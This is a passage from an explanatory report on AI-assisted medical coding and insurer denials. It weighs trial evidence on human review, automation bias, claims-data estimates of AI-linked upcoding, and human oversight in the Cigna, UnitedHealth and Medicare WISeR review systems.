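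The time savings also can't be used as a measure of accuracy. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time but had an F1 of 0.53 on the trial's records, while BioMistral saved less time and had an F1 of 0.75 or more. A third program saved time despite an F1 of only 0.22. An auditor could check whether accuracy held up by recoding a few hundred records from each arm without knowing which arm each record came from.

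Even the size of the time savings is uncertain. The share of records coded with AI help rose from 37 percent in October to 91 percent in December, so the aided records came more often from later in the trial. A national change of code version then cut the rotation short. Dai and colleagues did not adjust for the week, and they caution that changes in workload or staffing may have affected the results.

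### Trials that also score the software alone

An American study from 2013 included the missing comparison. The research foundation of AHIMA, the professional association for medical records managers, ran it with the Cleveland Clinic, with funding from 3M. *AHIMA study finds CAC successes*, a news item from ACDIS, an association for hospital documentation specialists, reports that six coders used computer-assisted coding on 25 inpatient records and six coded the same records without it. The patients had stayed 16 days on average, so the records were long. *For The Record*, a trade magazine, reports that the coders with software took 22 percent less time and that the hospital's coding leaders set the reference codes.

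The software had higher precision and recall with a coder than alone. Healthcare Innovation, another trade magazine, adds that the coder's review improved the precision of the diagnosis codes, which means coders were removing codes that didn't belong. The result is clear enough for the software of the time, but that software is now more than a decade old and assigned codes from ICD-9, the previous and much smaller classification.

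The most useful trial is Chinese and tested a system called CliniCoCo. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, recruited nine coders at a hospital in Jiangsu province: three seniors with more than five years' experience, three juniors with one to five years, and three interns with less than one. All nine coded the same ten records, which came from a different hospital. Each coder worked in only one of three ways:

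- by hand, from the record alone
- with a plain list of the software's suggested codes
- with the full system, which also highlighted the words behind each suggestion, showed similar past records and let the coder change how confident the software had to be before it suggested a code

In the doctor's own list of diagnoses, some entries were too vague, some were wrong and some diagnoses were missing. Coders with the full system were about three times as good at restoring the missing diagnoses as coders working by hand. The full system and the plain list both cut the time per record by 30 to 40 percent, to between 10 and 12 minutes. Coders took slightly longer with the full system than with the plain list but got better results.

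The senior coder using the full system had recall and precision of 0.95. Gao and colleagues say the system raised seniors' F1 from 0.72 to more than 0.93. The interns improved more than the seniors, by about 0.26 in recall and 0.25 in precision.

The researchers compared these results with a curve showing how the software performs alone. The software scores every possible code and lists those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff adds more of the right codes to the list but also more wrong ones, and the curve shows this trade-off at every cutoff. A coder whose result lies above the curve has done better than the software could alone at any cutoff.

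The seniors and juniors who used the full system were above the curve, and the intern was below it. This means that only the intern's changes to the software's list did more harm than good, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to have someone check the software. A trial without this curve would have counted interns as the system's greatest success, because they gained the most from it.

The trial is far too small to settle the matter. It divided nine coders among three levels of experience and three ways of working, so there was apparently one person in each combination. The senior who scored 0.95 with the system and the senior who worked by hand were therefore different people, and one may have been the better coder. The source hospital's records averaged about five codes each, so ten records contain around 50 codes, and missing one more would lower recall by about two percentage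 points. The software also chose among only the 100 most common codes. Its F1 was 0.82 on the larger set of records from which the ten came, but 0.77 when it used the full range of codes.

Still, the pattern makes sense. An experienced coder knows things the software doesn't and can tell when a suggestion is wrong, but an intern often can't and may reject a suggestion that is right. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that the interns' limited knowledge of coding held them back.

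All of these trials used older or smaller models than the benchmarks described earlier, which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Cook and colleagues' retrained Llama model tended to propose too many codes. They did not test it with coders but say that future studies should. A stronger model would probably make aided coders more accurate, but it would also leave them fewer errors to catch, so checking its output would be less likely to be worth the effort.

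### When a check raises accuracy

A short formula shows why. Suppose the software assigns one code to each record, such as the principal diagnosis, and a coder reviews it. Three numbers then determine the result:

- *a* is the software's accuracy, the share of its codes that are right.
- *c* is the share of its wrong codes that the coder replaces with the right one.
- *o* is the share of its right codes that the coder changes to a wrong one.

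The accuracy after review is the right codes that survive plus the wrong codes that the coder fixes:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

For illustration, a coder might correct 40 percent of the wrong codes and change 2 percent of the right ones to wrong ones. No coding trial has measured these rates.

| Software alone | Right codes spoiled, per 1,000 | Wrong codes fixed, per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
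|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 80 | 86.4% |
| 90% | 18 | 40 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 95.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 96.8% |

The same coder removes about a third of the errors when the software is 80 percent accurate, removes almost none when it is 95 percent accurate, and adds errors when it is 98 percent accurate. The coder adds as many errors as they remove when the software's accuracy is *c* ÷ (*c* + *o*), which here is 95.2 percent. Above that accuracy, the hospital would make fewer errors by sending the software's codes unchecked.

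The claim that reviewers add little can therefore be true at some hospitals but not others. It is most plausible for simple, common visits, where software is most accurate. In the studies described earlier, software scored low enough on inpatient stays that even a mediocre check should help. The claim is also true wherever people approve codes or denials in batches without reading them, because they neither correct errors nor introduce new ones.

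When the software is very accurate, avoiding bad changes matters more than catching extra errors. Suppose the software gets 95 percent of codes right and a coder fixes 40 percent of its errors. Final accuracy is 95.1 percent if the coder also changes 2 percent of the right codes to wrong ones, and 96.5 percent if the coder does this to only 0.5 percent. A coder who still spoiled 2 percent would have to fix about 69 percent of the errors to reach 96.5 percent. A hospital might therefore ask coders to cite the passage in the record that justifies a change.

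The formula counts every code equally, although one wrong code may cost thousands of dollars and another nothing. Codes that the software missed need a separate calculation, because the coder has to find them in the record without a prompt. *c* may also fall as software improves, if the remaining errors are the subtle ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the counts in the study imply that the AI's own answers were right 87.5 percent of the time. The physicians ended up right on 34 percent of the questions that the AI got wrong (*c*) and wrong on 10 percent of those it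 got right (*o*). At these rates, review helps only if the AI is less than about 76 percent accurate.

Two other medical studies fit the same pattern. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed throat disease before and after seeing the output of a model that analyzes sound. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The first two rows of the table give the share of correct answers, and the third gives median scores for diagnostic reasoning.

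| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Throat disease (calculated from the study's subgroups) | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| Written cases with GPT-4 (described by Sánchez) | 74% | 76% | 92% |

In all three, the people with AI did at least slightly better than the people without it, and worse than the AI alone.

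In all three studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, which made it hard for them to add anything, so the results don't show that coders make software worse. An experienced coder may come closer to the software's accuracy or exceed it, like CliniCoCo's seniors. The physicians' task also differed from review, because most of them committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right and the physician ended up wrong in 67 cases. In 61 of those, the physician had started with a wrong answer and not adopted the AI's. A coder who sees the AI's suggestion first may be more willing to accept it, but also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

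### Automation bias

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, which Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. They showed the radiologists a rating for each mammogram that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

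| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the review formula to 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Since 70 percent of the suggestions were right, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the fake AI, and only slightly. The CliniCoCo result was similar, though the profession and task were different. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the fake AI had labeled wrongly.

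The drop from 80 to 20 percent overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestion. In the throat disease study, on the cases the model got wrong, clinicians' accuracy fell from 38.6 percent without its suggestion to 29.9 percent with it. In the 102 cases where the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, the clinician switched answers 24 times. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians in the same position switched in 17 of 48 cases.

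Clinicians who already had the right answer gave it up between a quarter and about a third of the time. The figure for coders could be higher, because these clinicians had to record their own judgment first, which gives a person something to defend, while a coder using computer-assisted coding usually begins with the software's list. It could also be lower, because coders can check most suggestions directly. If the software proposes acute respiratory failure, the coder can search the record for it, whereas a radiologist who doubts a rating can only look at the same image again.

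The mammography experiment shows that trained people can follow wrong advice in a test where their answers have no consequences. It can't be used to estimate *c* for coders. The advice was wrong 30 percent of the time, a far higher error rate than that of mammography software in actual use, though not higher than that of some coding software. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Training doesn't reliably prevent the effect. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones.

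A missing suggestion can also mislead people. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the closest evidence there is on whether coders who start from a list overlook missing codes. CliniCoCo's good results on missing diagnoses don't settle the question, because those diagnoses were missing from the doctor's list and the software could still suggest them.

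Showing evidence beside a suggestion had mixed effects in the skin disease study. When the AI was right and the physician had started out wrong, physicians adopted the AI's answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34 percent of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, they abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. A medical coder could make the same mistake. If a record mentions a disease that the patient had years ago, a coder who sees the mention highlighted may take it as support for billing the disease today.

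People's habits also change after a trial ends. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some rejected about half of its findings and others almost none. The radiologists may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Either way, values of *c* and *o* from a three-month trial may not hold in the second year.

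### Reviewing only the doubtful records

If review helps most where the software is weakest, it makes sense to send human coders only the doubtful records. Suppose software assigns 1,000 codes and gets 900 right. It marks 800 as confident, and 96 percent of those are right. It marks the other 200 as doubtful, and 66 percent of those are right. The table applies the formula to the coder from the earlier example and to a more careful one. These figures are also illustrative.

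| What the coder reviews | Right codes, if the coder fixes 40% and spoils 2% | Right codes, if the coder fixes 60% and spoils 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 900 |
| The 200 doubtful codes | 925 | 940 |
| All 1,000 codes | 922 | 956 |

With the first coder, checking everything is slightly worse than checking a fifth of the codes, because the coder spoils more of the high-confidence codes than they fix. With the careful coder, checking everything is better, but 800 more reviews produce only about 15 more correct codes. Those reviews might be worth paying for if each error were a false major complication like the one in the heart failure example, worth at least $2,900. They almost certainly wouldn't be for diagnoses on routine emergency visits, which don't affect the payment.

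The case for selective review depends on whether the software's confidence predicts its accuracy. If the two are unrelated, choosing a fifth of the records by confidence is no better than choosing them at random, and reviewing them brings only a fifth of the benefit or harm of full review. The emergency department model described earlier did well on this measure, because 99 percent of its level 5 predictions above the confidence threshold were right. If the illustrative first coder reviewed those predictions, their accuracy would fall to about 97 percent.

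Chanda and colleagues' results suggest another way to sort, by whether the sources support the answer. The AI was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. You and colleagues propose something similar for coders. In their test, coders judged that the displayed passages fully supported almost half of the suggested codes, and the researchers say coders could accept such codes without reading the whole record. Nearly all the other codes were partly supported, and for these the coder would check only the part that lacked evidence.

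Sorting this way would save a lot of reading, but it leaves some errors in the group that nobody checks fully. In the skin disease study, 24 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated had a wrong AI answer, and 11 of those 24 answers seemed to have a supporting source. Reviewing only the unsupported answers would have missed nearly half of the errors. Asking the same physicians to review everything might not have caught many more, since wrong answers with apparent support misled them most. A hospital that accepts high-confidence codes without full review needs another way to find the errors among them, such as having an auditor code a random sample of cases from the full record without seeing the software's list.

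## What claims data show where hospitals use AI coding

The coding trials each involved only a few coders. Insurers' claims data cover millions of hospital stays and can show whether bills changed as hospitals adopted AI. The data contain codes and payments but no medical records, so researchers can't use them to check whether a code was right. They can use them to measure coding intensity, meaning how many diagnoses and services hospitals code for similar patients and how severe the coded diagnoses are.

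The most prominent evidence comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover more than 100 million people. In March 2026 it estimated that hospitals' AI coding had cost its member companies about $2.3 billion, and in September it published an estimate of $942 million. The two estimates cover different services and years, so the second is not a correction of the first.

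### The March analysis

The March analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), examined hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 in Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members. It counted a stay as complex if its DRG included a lesser or major complication. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the 10 percent of hospitals where complex coding grew most, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the rest.

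This comparison provides no direct evidence about AI, because the researchers sorted hospitals by growth in complex coding and then noted that the growth coincided with the spread of AI tools. Sorting hospitals this way always produces a fast-growing group, and chance exaggerates its growth. Chance probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, since the fast-growing group's share climbed fairly steadily over the three years.

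The association identified AI use more directly in a web article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. It reviewed hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI or whose vendors had disclosed it. At one of them, a complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after the hospital announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the same state. The association then found other hospitals nationwide with the same billing patterns as the known AI users. If the cost estimate includes those hospitals, it is partly circular, because rising complexity is both the sign of AI use and the effect the association attributes to it. Some hospitals in the comparison group may also have adopted AI without announcing it, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

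Wennberg and colleagues looked most closely at anemia from heavy bleeding in women giving birth. The diagnosis counts as a lesser complication, so it can raise the payment. They compared it with blood transfusions, a common treatment that is reliably recorded in claims. The table gives shares of maternity stays.

| Hospitals | Anemia coded, spring 2022 | Anemia coded, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
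|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, anemia coding tripled while transfusions rose by half. Those hospitals initially coded anemia at about half the rate of the others, so roughly half of their increase could be catching up, but the rest took them well above the others. Still, the lack of a transfusion is weak evidence against any single diagnosis, because even in the second group, at most about one in seven women with the code could have had a transfusion.

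One Blue Cross plan also checked medical records. It chose a hospital system that was among the most extreme in the country, where the share of maternity stays with this code had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. The plan and its obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, most of the increase was unsupported.

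This audit is the best evidence of upcoding in the association's work. But it covers a single hospital system that the plan picked for its unusual numbers, and the plan stands to gain when it finds unsupported codes. Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many cases the plan reviewed, which criteria it used or whether the hospital system used AI. The audit also covered only women who had the code, so it couldn't find women whose anemia the hospital failed to code.

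### How the $942 million relates to the earlier figure

*Payer study* (HFMA, 2026), a news article from the association for hospital finance staff, breaks down the March total. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), a Reuters report, gives the September details.

| | March estimate | September estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | $663 million | $942 million |
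| Outpatient care | at least $1.67 billion | not included |
| Total | about $2.3 billion | $942 million |
| Period | April 2022 to March 2025 | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |

The September figure should therefore be compared with $663 million. Adding the two would count some spending twice because the periods overlap. Spread over the association's members, $942 million is less than $5 per person per year. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of health plans in a PwC survey ranked providers' AI tools among the top three pressures on next year's costs. But labor and supplies still account for more of the increase, according to Fortune (2026).

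About $650 million of the September total came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Anemia diagnoses also rose without a matching rise in transfusions. The association says such diagnoses may come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), a news site's account of the study and reactions to it.

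Both estimates compare recent coding with an earlier period. In March, the researchers calculated what the later stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed. This method removes the effect of price increases, but it includes added complexity from every cause, such as sicker patients, and growth that would have happened without AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals billed for more severe stays from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, when people did the coding.

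The association's executives are more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, told CNBC that multiple factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI appears to be "playing a role". According to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said some of the change may be correct coding but thought upcoding more likely. Hashmi asked why coding would diverge between two similar hospitals treating similar patients. Different software could be the reason, but a new documentation program, new staff or a consultant's advice could also explain it.

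### The replies from hospitals and billing companies

Hospitals say their patients are sicker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), a fact sheet published a month before the September study, the American Hospital Association points to an aging population, more chronic disease and the shift of simpler care out of hospitals. It attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker patients, and reports that the case-mix index rose about 5 percent over the same years. That index averages DRG weights, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker.

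These trends are real, but they only partly fit the Blue Cross data. Aging matters less among commercially insured patients, most of whom are under 65. The move to outpatient care could well explain a rising share of complex surgical stays, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in maternity wards. Neither trend explains why anemia coding tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

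Billing companies say their tools correct years of under-documentation, and they blame the billing system for the higher costs (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Shawn Stack of HFMA similarly argues that the March study wrongly treats better documentation as aggressive coding. A woman can have anemia after childbirth without needing a transfusion, because doctors often treat it with iron, medication or observation.

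The coding rules support him on that point. Cheryl Ericson, a documentation consultant, explains in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. Ericson also concedes that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" on this diagnosis and that some hospitals may over-report it. She would not ask a surgeon to document the anemia based on routine daily blood counts alone, but a program that searches for low laboratory values could easily do so.

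The American Hospital Association also cites changes in coding rules. New rules for visit levels affect doctors' fees and outpatient bills, but they don't change the DRG for a hospital stay. Revised diagnosis codes could change it, but a national revision should affect most hospitals, not mainly a tenth of them.

Finally, the hospitals accuse insurers of a double standard. According to the fact sheet, some insurers automatically reduce payment for higher-level care without looking at the record, while telling the government that their members are sicker. The fact sheet cites MedPAC's estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. If true, this is a reason to distrust insurers, but it isn't evidence that hospitals' codes are right.

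Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Insurers pay less if regulators and employers accept that the extra codes are unjustified. Hospitals keep the added payments, and vendors cite those payments to sell their products. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026 and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million.

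Two health economists without a direct stake think both sides are partly right. Christopher Whaley of Brown University told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota thinks the truth is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending for the same care.

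### AI note-taking and visit levels

Much of the March total concerned outpatient care, where an AI scribe can affect the bill by adding detail to the doctor's note. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* compares the visit levels billed from 2018 to 2024 by six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Trilliant is a data company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers. The share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones.

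The study has no comparison group of systems without scribes. Most scribe adoption came late in the period, and a national rule change in 2021 based visit levels on medical decision making or total time, giving less weight to the history and physical examination. Trilliant's earlier research found that in physicians' offices generally, the share of visits billed at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the rise at the six systems would have happened without scribes.

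Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would require some kind of conspiracy across unrelated health systems. That is a reasonable point about intent, but it doesn't show that the codes are accurate, since several hospitals could buy similar software and all overbill without anyone planning it. Trilliant acknowledges that even a difference of $10 to $40 per visit would add up to millions of dollars if software caused it systematically.

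In its July 2026 brief, GAO says AI coding tools could increase spending if they capture more diagnoses and services, but it calls the overall effect uncertain. The brief is not an audit, and GAO did not test any software. The only accuracy figure it gives for coding is the developer's 95 percent, mentioned earlier. GAO says policymakers need more information on performance before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate.

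### What a record audit could settle

An audit of medical records could separate the explanations if it sampled claims at random instead of covering only suspicious ones. The samples would need to come from before and after adoption, at hospitals that adopted the software and at similar ones that didn't. Auditors would recode each record under the same edition of the coding rules, without knowing the hospital, the date or the original codes.

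| Explanation | What the auditors would find after adoption |
|---|---|
| Upcoding | More of the hospital's codes lack support in the record |
| Fuller capture of real illness | The hospital misses fewer conditions that the record supports |
| Sicker patients | The auditors' own codes become more severe |
| Changed rules | The hospital's codes change but the auditors' don't, and hospitals without the software show the same change |

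More than one of these could be true. AI scribes add a further difficulty because they change the record itself. A fuller note could lead auditors to assign more severe codes to patients who are no sicker. Laboratory results don't depend on how the doctor writes, so in the anemia dispute, auditors could compare women with the same hemoglobin levels before and after adoption. Insurers and hospitals would first have to agree on which level counts as anemia, or the audit would end in an argument like the one over sepsis.

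Trilliant suggests checking each claim against the scribe's digital record of the visit. This would be a good test of whether the doctor and patient discussed what the note describes. But GAO points out that some tools don't store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checking.

### Why the effect of the human check is missing

None of these analyses can measure the effect of human review. A claim lists the codes but not who chose them, and neither Blue Cross nor Trilliant separated claims that a coder had reviewed from those submitted without review. A hospital that announces an AI coding tool may have coders read every record, only the doubtful ones or none. The announcements that Wennberg and colleagues collected also cover different products, including scribes, autonomous coding and programs that search records for missed diagnoses before billing. The American Hospital Association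 calls human validation "essential" but gives no figures on how often it changes a code.

Even a careful coder might not have prevented the rise in anemia codes if doctors had written the diagnosis in the record. The doctor who signs the note is better placed to catch a mistaken diagnosis.

Reviewers can also catch more errors of one kind than another. As an example with invented error counts, suppose software codes 1,000 hospital stays, missing a real complication in 60 and adding an unsupported one in another 60. Each complication adds about $1,900 to the bill, the difference between payment for heart failure with a lesser complication and payment for heart failure with none.

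| | Missed complications | Unsupported complications | Total errors | Net overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60 | 60 | 120 | $0 |
| Reviewer corrects half of each kind | 30 | 30 | 60 | $0 |
| Reviewer looks mainly for missed revenue | 10 | 55 | 65 | about $86,000 |

Both reviewers remove about half the errors and would score almost equally in an accuracy study. The bills were right on average before review, but after the second reviewer's changes they add up to a substantial overpayment. A hospital that judges reviewers by the revenue they find would prefer the second one.

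The evidence that this happens is indirect. Vendors advertise the money their tools bring in. Wennberg and colleagues list case studies in which SmarterDx, which sells software that checks records before billing, claims $5.3 million a year in net new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. Another vendor, Arintra, reported a 5.1 percent increase in revenue at Mercyhealth. One-way review could produce these figures, but so could a balanced check at a hospital that had been missing more codes than it invented. The insurers also chose the examples to support their case.

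The Kaohsiung comparison is similarly ambiguous. Where payment differed significantly, the coders' codes nearly always led to higher payment than the software's, but the software may have missed many codes that applied. A hospital could check whether its own reviewers correct errors in both directions by counting the codes they add and remove, and by having an auditor with no revenue target check a random sample of changed and unchanged records.

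## What insurers' reviewers do with automated denials

Human reviewers at insurers mostly check denials that software has proposed. One measure of what they contribute is the override rate, the share of these proposed denials that reviewers change to approvals.

No override rate appears to be public for any of the three best-known American systems: Cigna's PxDx, UnitedHealth's nH Predict, and the Medicare pilot WISeR. Leaked figures show how fast doctors signed PxDx denials. Public information about nH Predict comes mainly from a lawsuit's allegations and the company's reply. Government records on WISeR cover delays and denials in some detail but include little about how its reviewers work.

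### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

For its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that would qualify each one for payment. When a claim arrives after treatment, the software compares its procedure code with its diagnosis codes. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim joins a queue for denial, and a medical director (a doctor Cigna employs to review claims) signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reconstructed this process in a 2023 investigation, using company documents and interviews with former employees.

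The software checks only whether the codes match, not whether the patient needed the test. If a coder left out the diagnosis that justified the test, the claim could fail even though the medical record supports it.

Former employees said that the medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the design, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

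According to Cigna's own records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. An internal scorecard for January and February lists 121,000 denials by one doctor, more than 80,000 by another and more than 63,000 by a third. At the average speed, the first doctor's denials would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week. At five minutes per claim, the company's denials would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

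Former doctors said the scorecard counts denials. It does not show how many claims a doctor sent back for payment, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. The override rate is therefore unknown, though it must have been close to zero if doctors signed whole batches unread.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, calling that "incorrect", but declined to explain further and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It added that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The reviews do follow treatment, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

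Cigna's description of the approvals may well be accurate, since a list of acceptable pairs can approve some claims and refuse others. A 2014 company presentation shows the list's effect on one test, which checks for nerve damage. Cigna had been paying for the test for every condition without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding it to the list would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. For this test, PxDx replaced automatic payment, rather than careful review, with automatic denial for some diagnoses, and the denials carried a doctor's signature.

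The investigation's main example is a $350 blood test for vitamin D. A doctor ordered it for a patient with persistent bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid after an outside doctor read the record and found the test necessary. Matching codes works badly for tests like this one because the doctor often can't record the diagnosis until the result comes back. The second Cigna doctor apparently consulted the records and still reached the wrong answer, so more time alone would not have fixed the problem.

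### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth acquired the software's developer, naviHealth, in 2020. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) summarizes a class action complaint about the software. According to the complaint, nH Predict compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients and predicts how much care the patient "should" require.

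The complaint, filed in Minnesota in November 2023 for the estates of two patients, alleges that nH Predict's forecast determines when UnitedHealthcare stops paying and that people barely review the decision. The company says the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", which it says depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell families and caregivers what assistance a patient may need.

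Neither account shows how much the reviewers contributed. The company's statement does not describe what a reviewer sees, how long a review takes or how often coverage runs past the forecast date. The complaint's most quoted figure, a 90 percent error rate, comes from appeals. The complaint says only about 0.2 percent of policyholders file one, so the figure is not an error rate for all denials.

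One of the two patients, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke at 74 and, according to the complaint, was prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare refused further coverage after 20 days in a nursing facility, lost an appeal, and refused again after 40 days. Someone who looked at the case evidently disagreed with the first refusal. But without the software's forecast, it isn't possible to tell whether the software prompted either refusal or whether a reviewer had already extended the stay beyond the forecast.

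The company's statement and the complaint could also both be partly right. A reviewer can apply Medicare's criteria to every patient and still start from the forecast and look for reasons to end coverage around the predicted date. It is harder to tell whether a reviewer has overridden a forecast than a yes-or-no recommendation. If the software predicts 17 days and a reviewer ends coverage on day 18, the reviewer has technically departed from the forecast but has hardly exercised independent judgment.

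A forecast can be accurate on average and still wrong for a particular patient. Among patients who look alike in the database, some might go home after 10 days and others need 35. A useful reviewer would notice from the therapists' notes that a patient was recovering slowly, and extend the stay. UnitedHealth could test whether reviewers do this by comparing forecasts with the dates coverage ended. If reviewers treat the forecast as a rough guide, the end dates should follow each patient's progress. If they largely defer to it, coverage will end close to the forecast date even for patients whose notes describe a slow recovery. A close match for other patients would prove little, since a good forecast would often be near the right date anyway.

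### The rules on human review in WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model expands prior authorization in original Medicare, the part of the program that the government runs itself. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one private company reviewing requests in each state. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. It could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

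Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors and hospitals can either request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, the vendor uses software and clinicians to compare the medical record with Medicare's published coverage criteria. The vendor "affirms" a request for approval that meets the criteria. Before the vendor refuses a request (a "non-affirmation"), one of its clinicians must conduct a medical review and confirm that the request does not meet them.

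According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, technology alone can't refuse a request, and the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Human reviewers can therefore catch requests that the software wrongly marked for refusal, but not those it wrongly approved. This protects patients from unjustified refusals, but Medicare may pay for some treatment it shouldn't.

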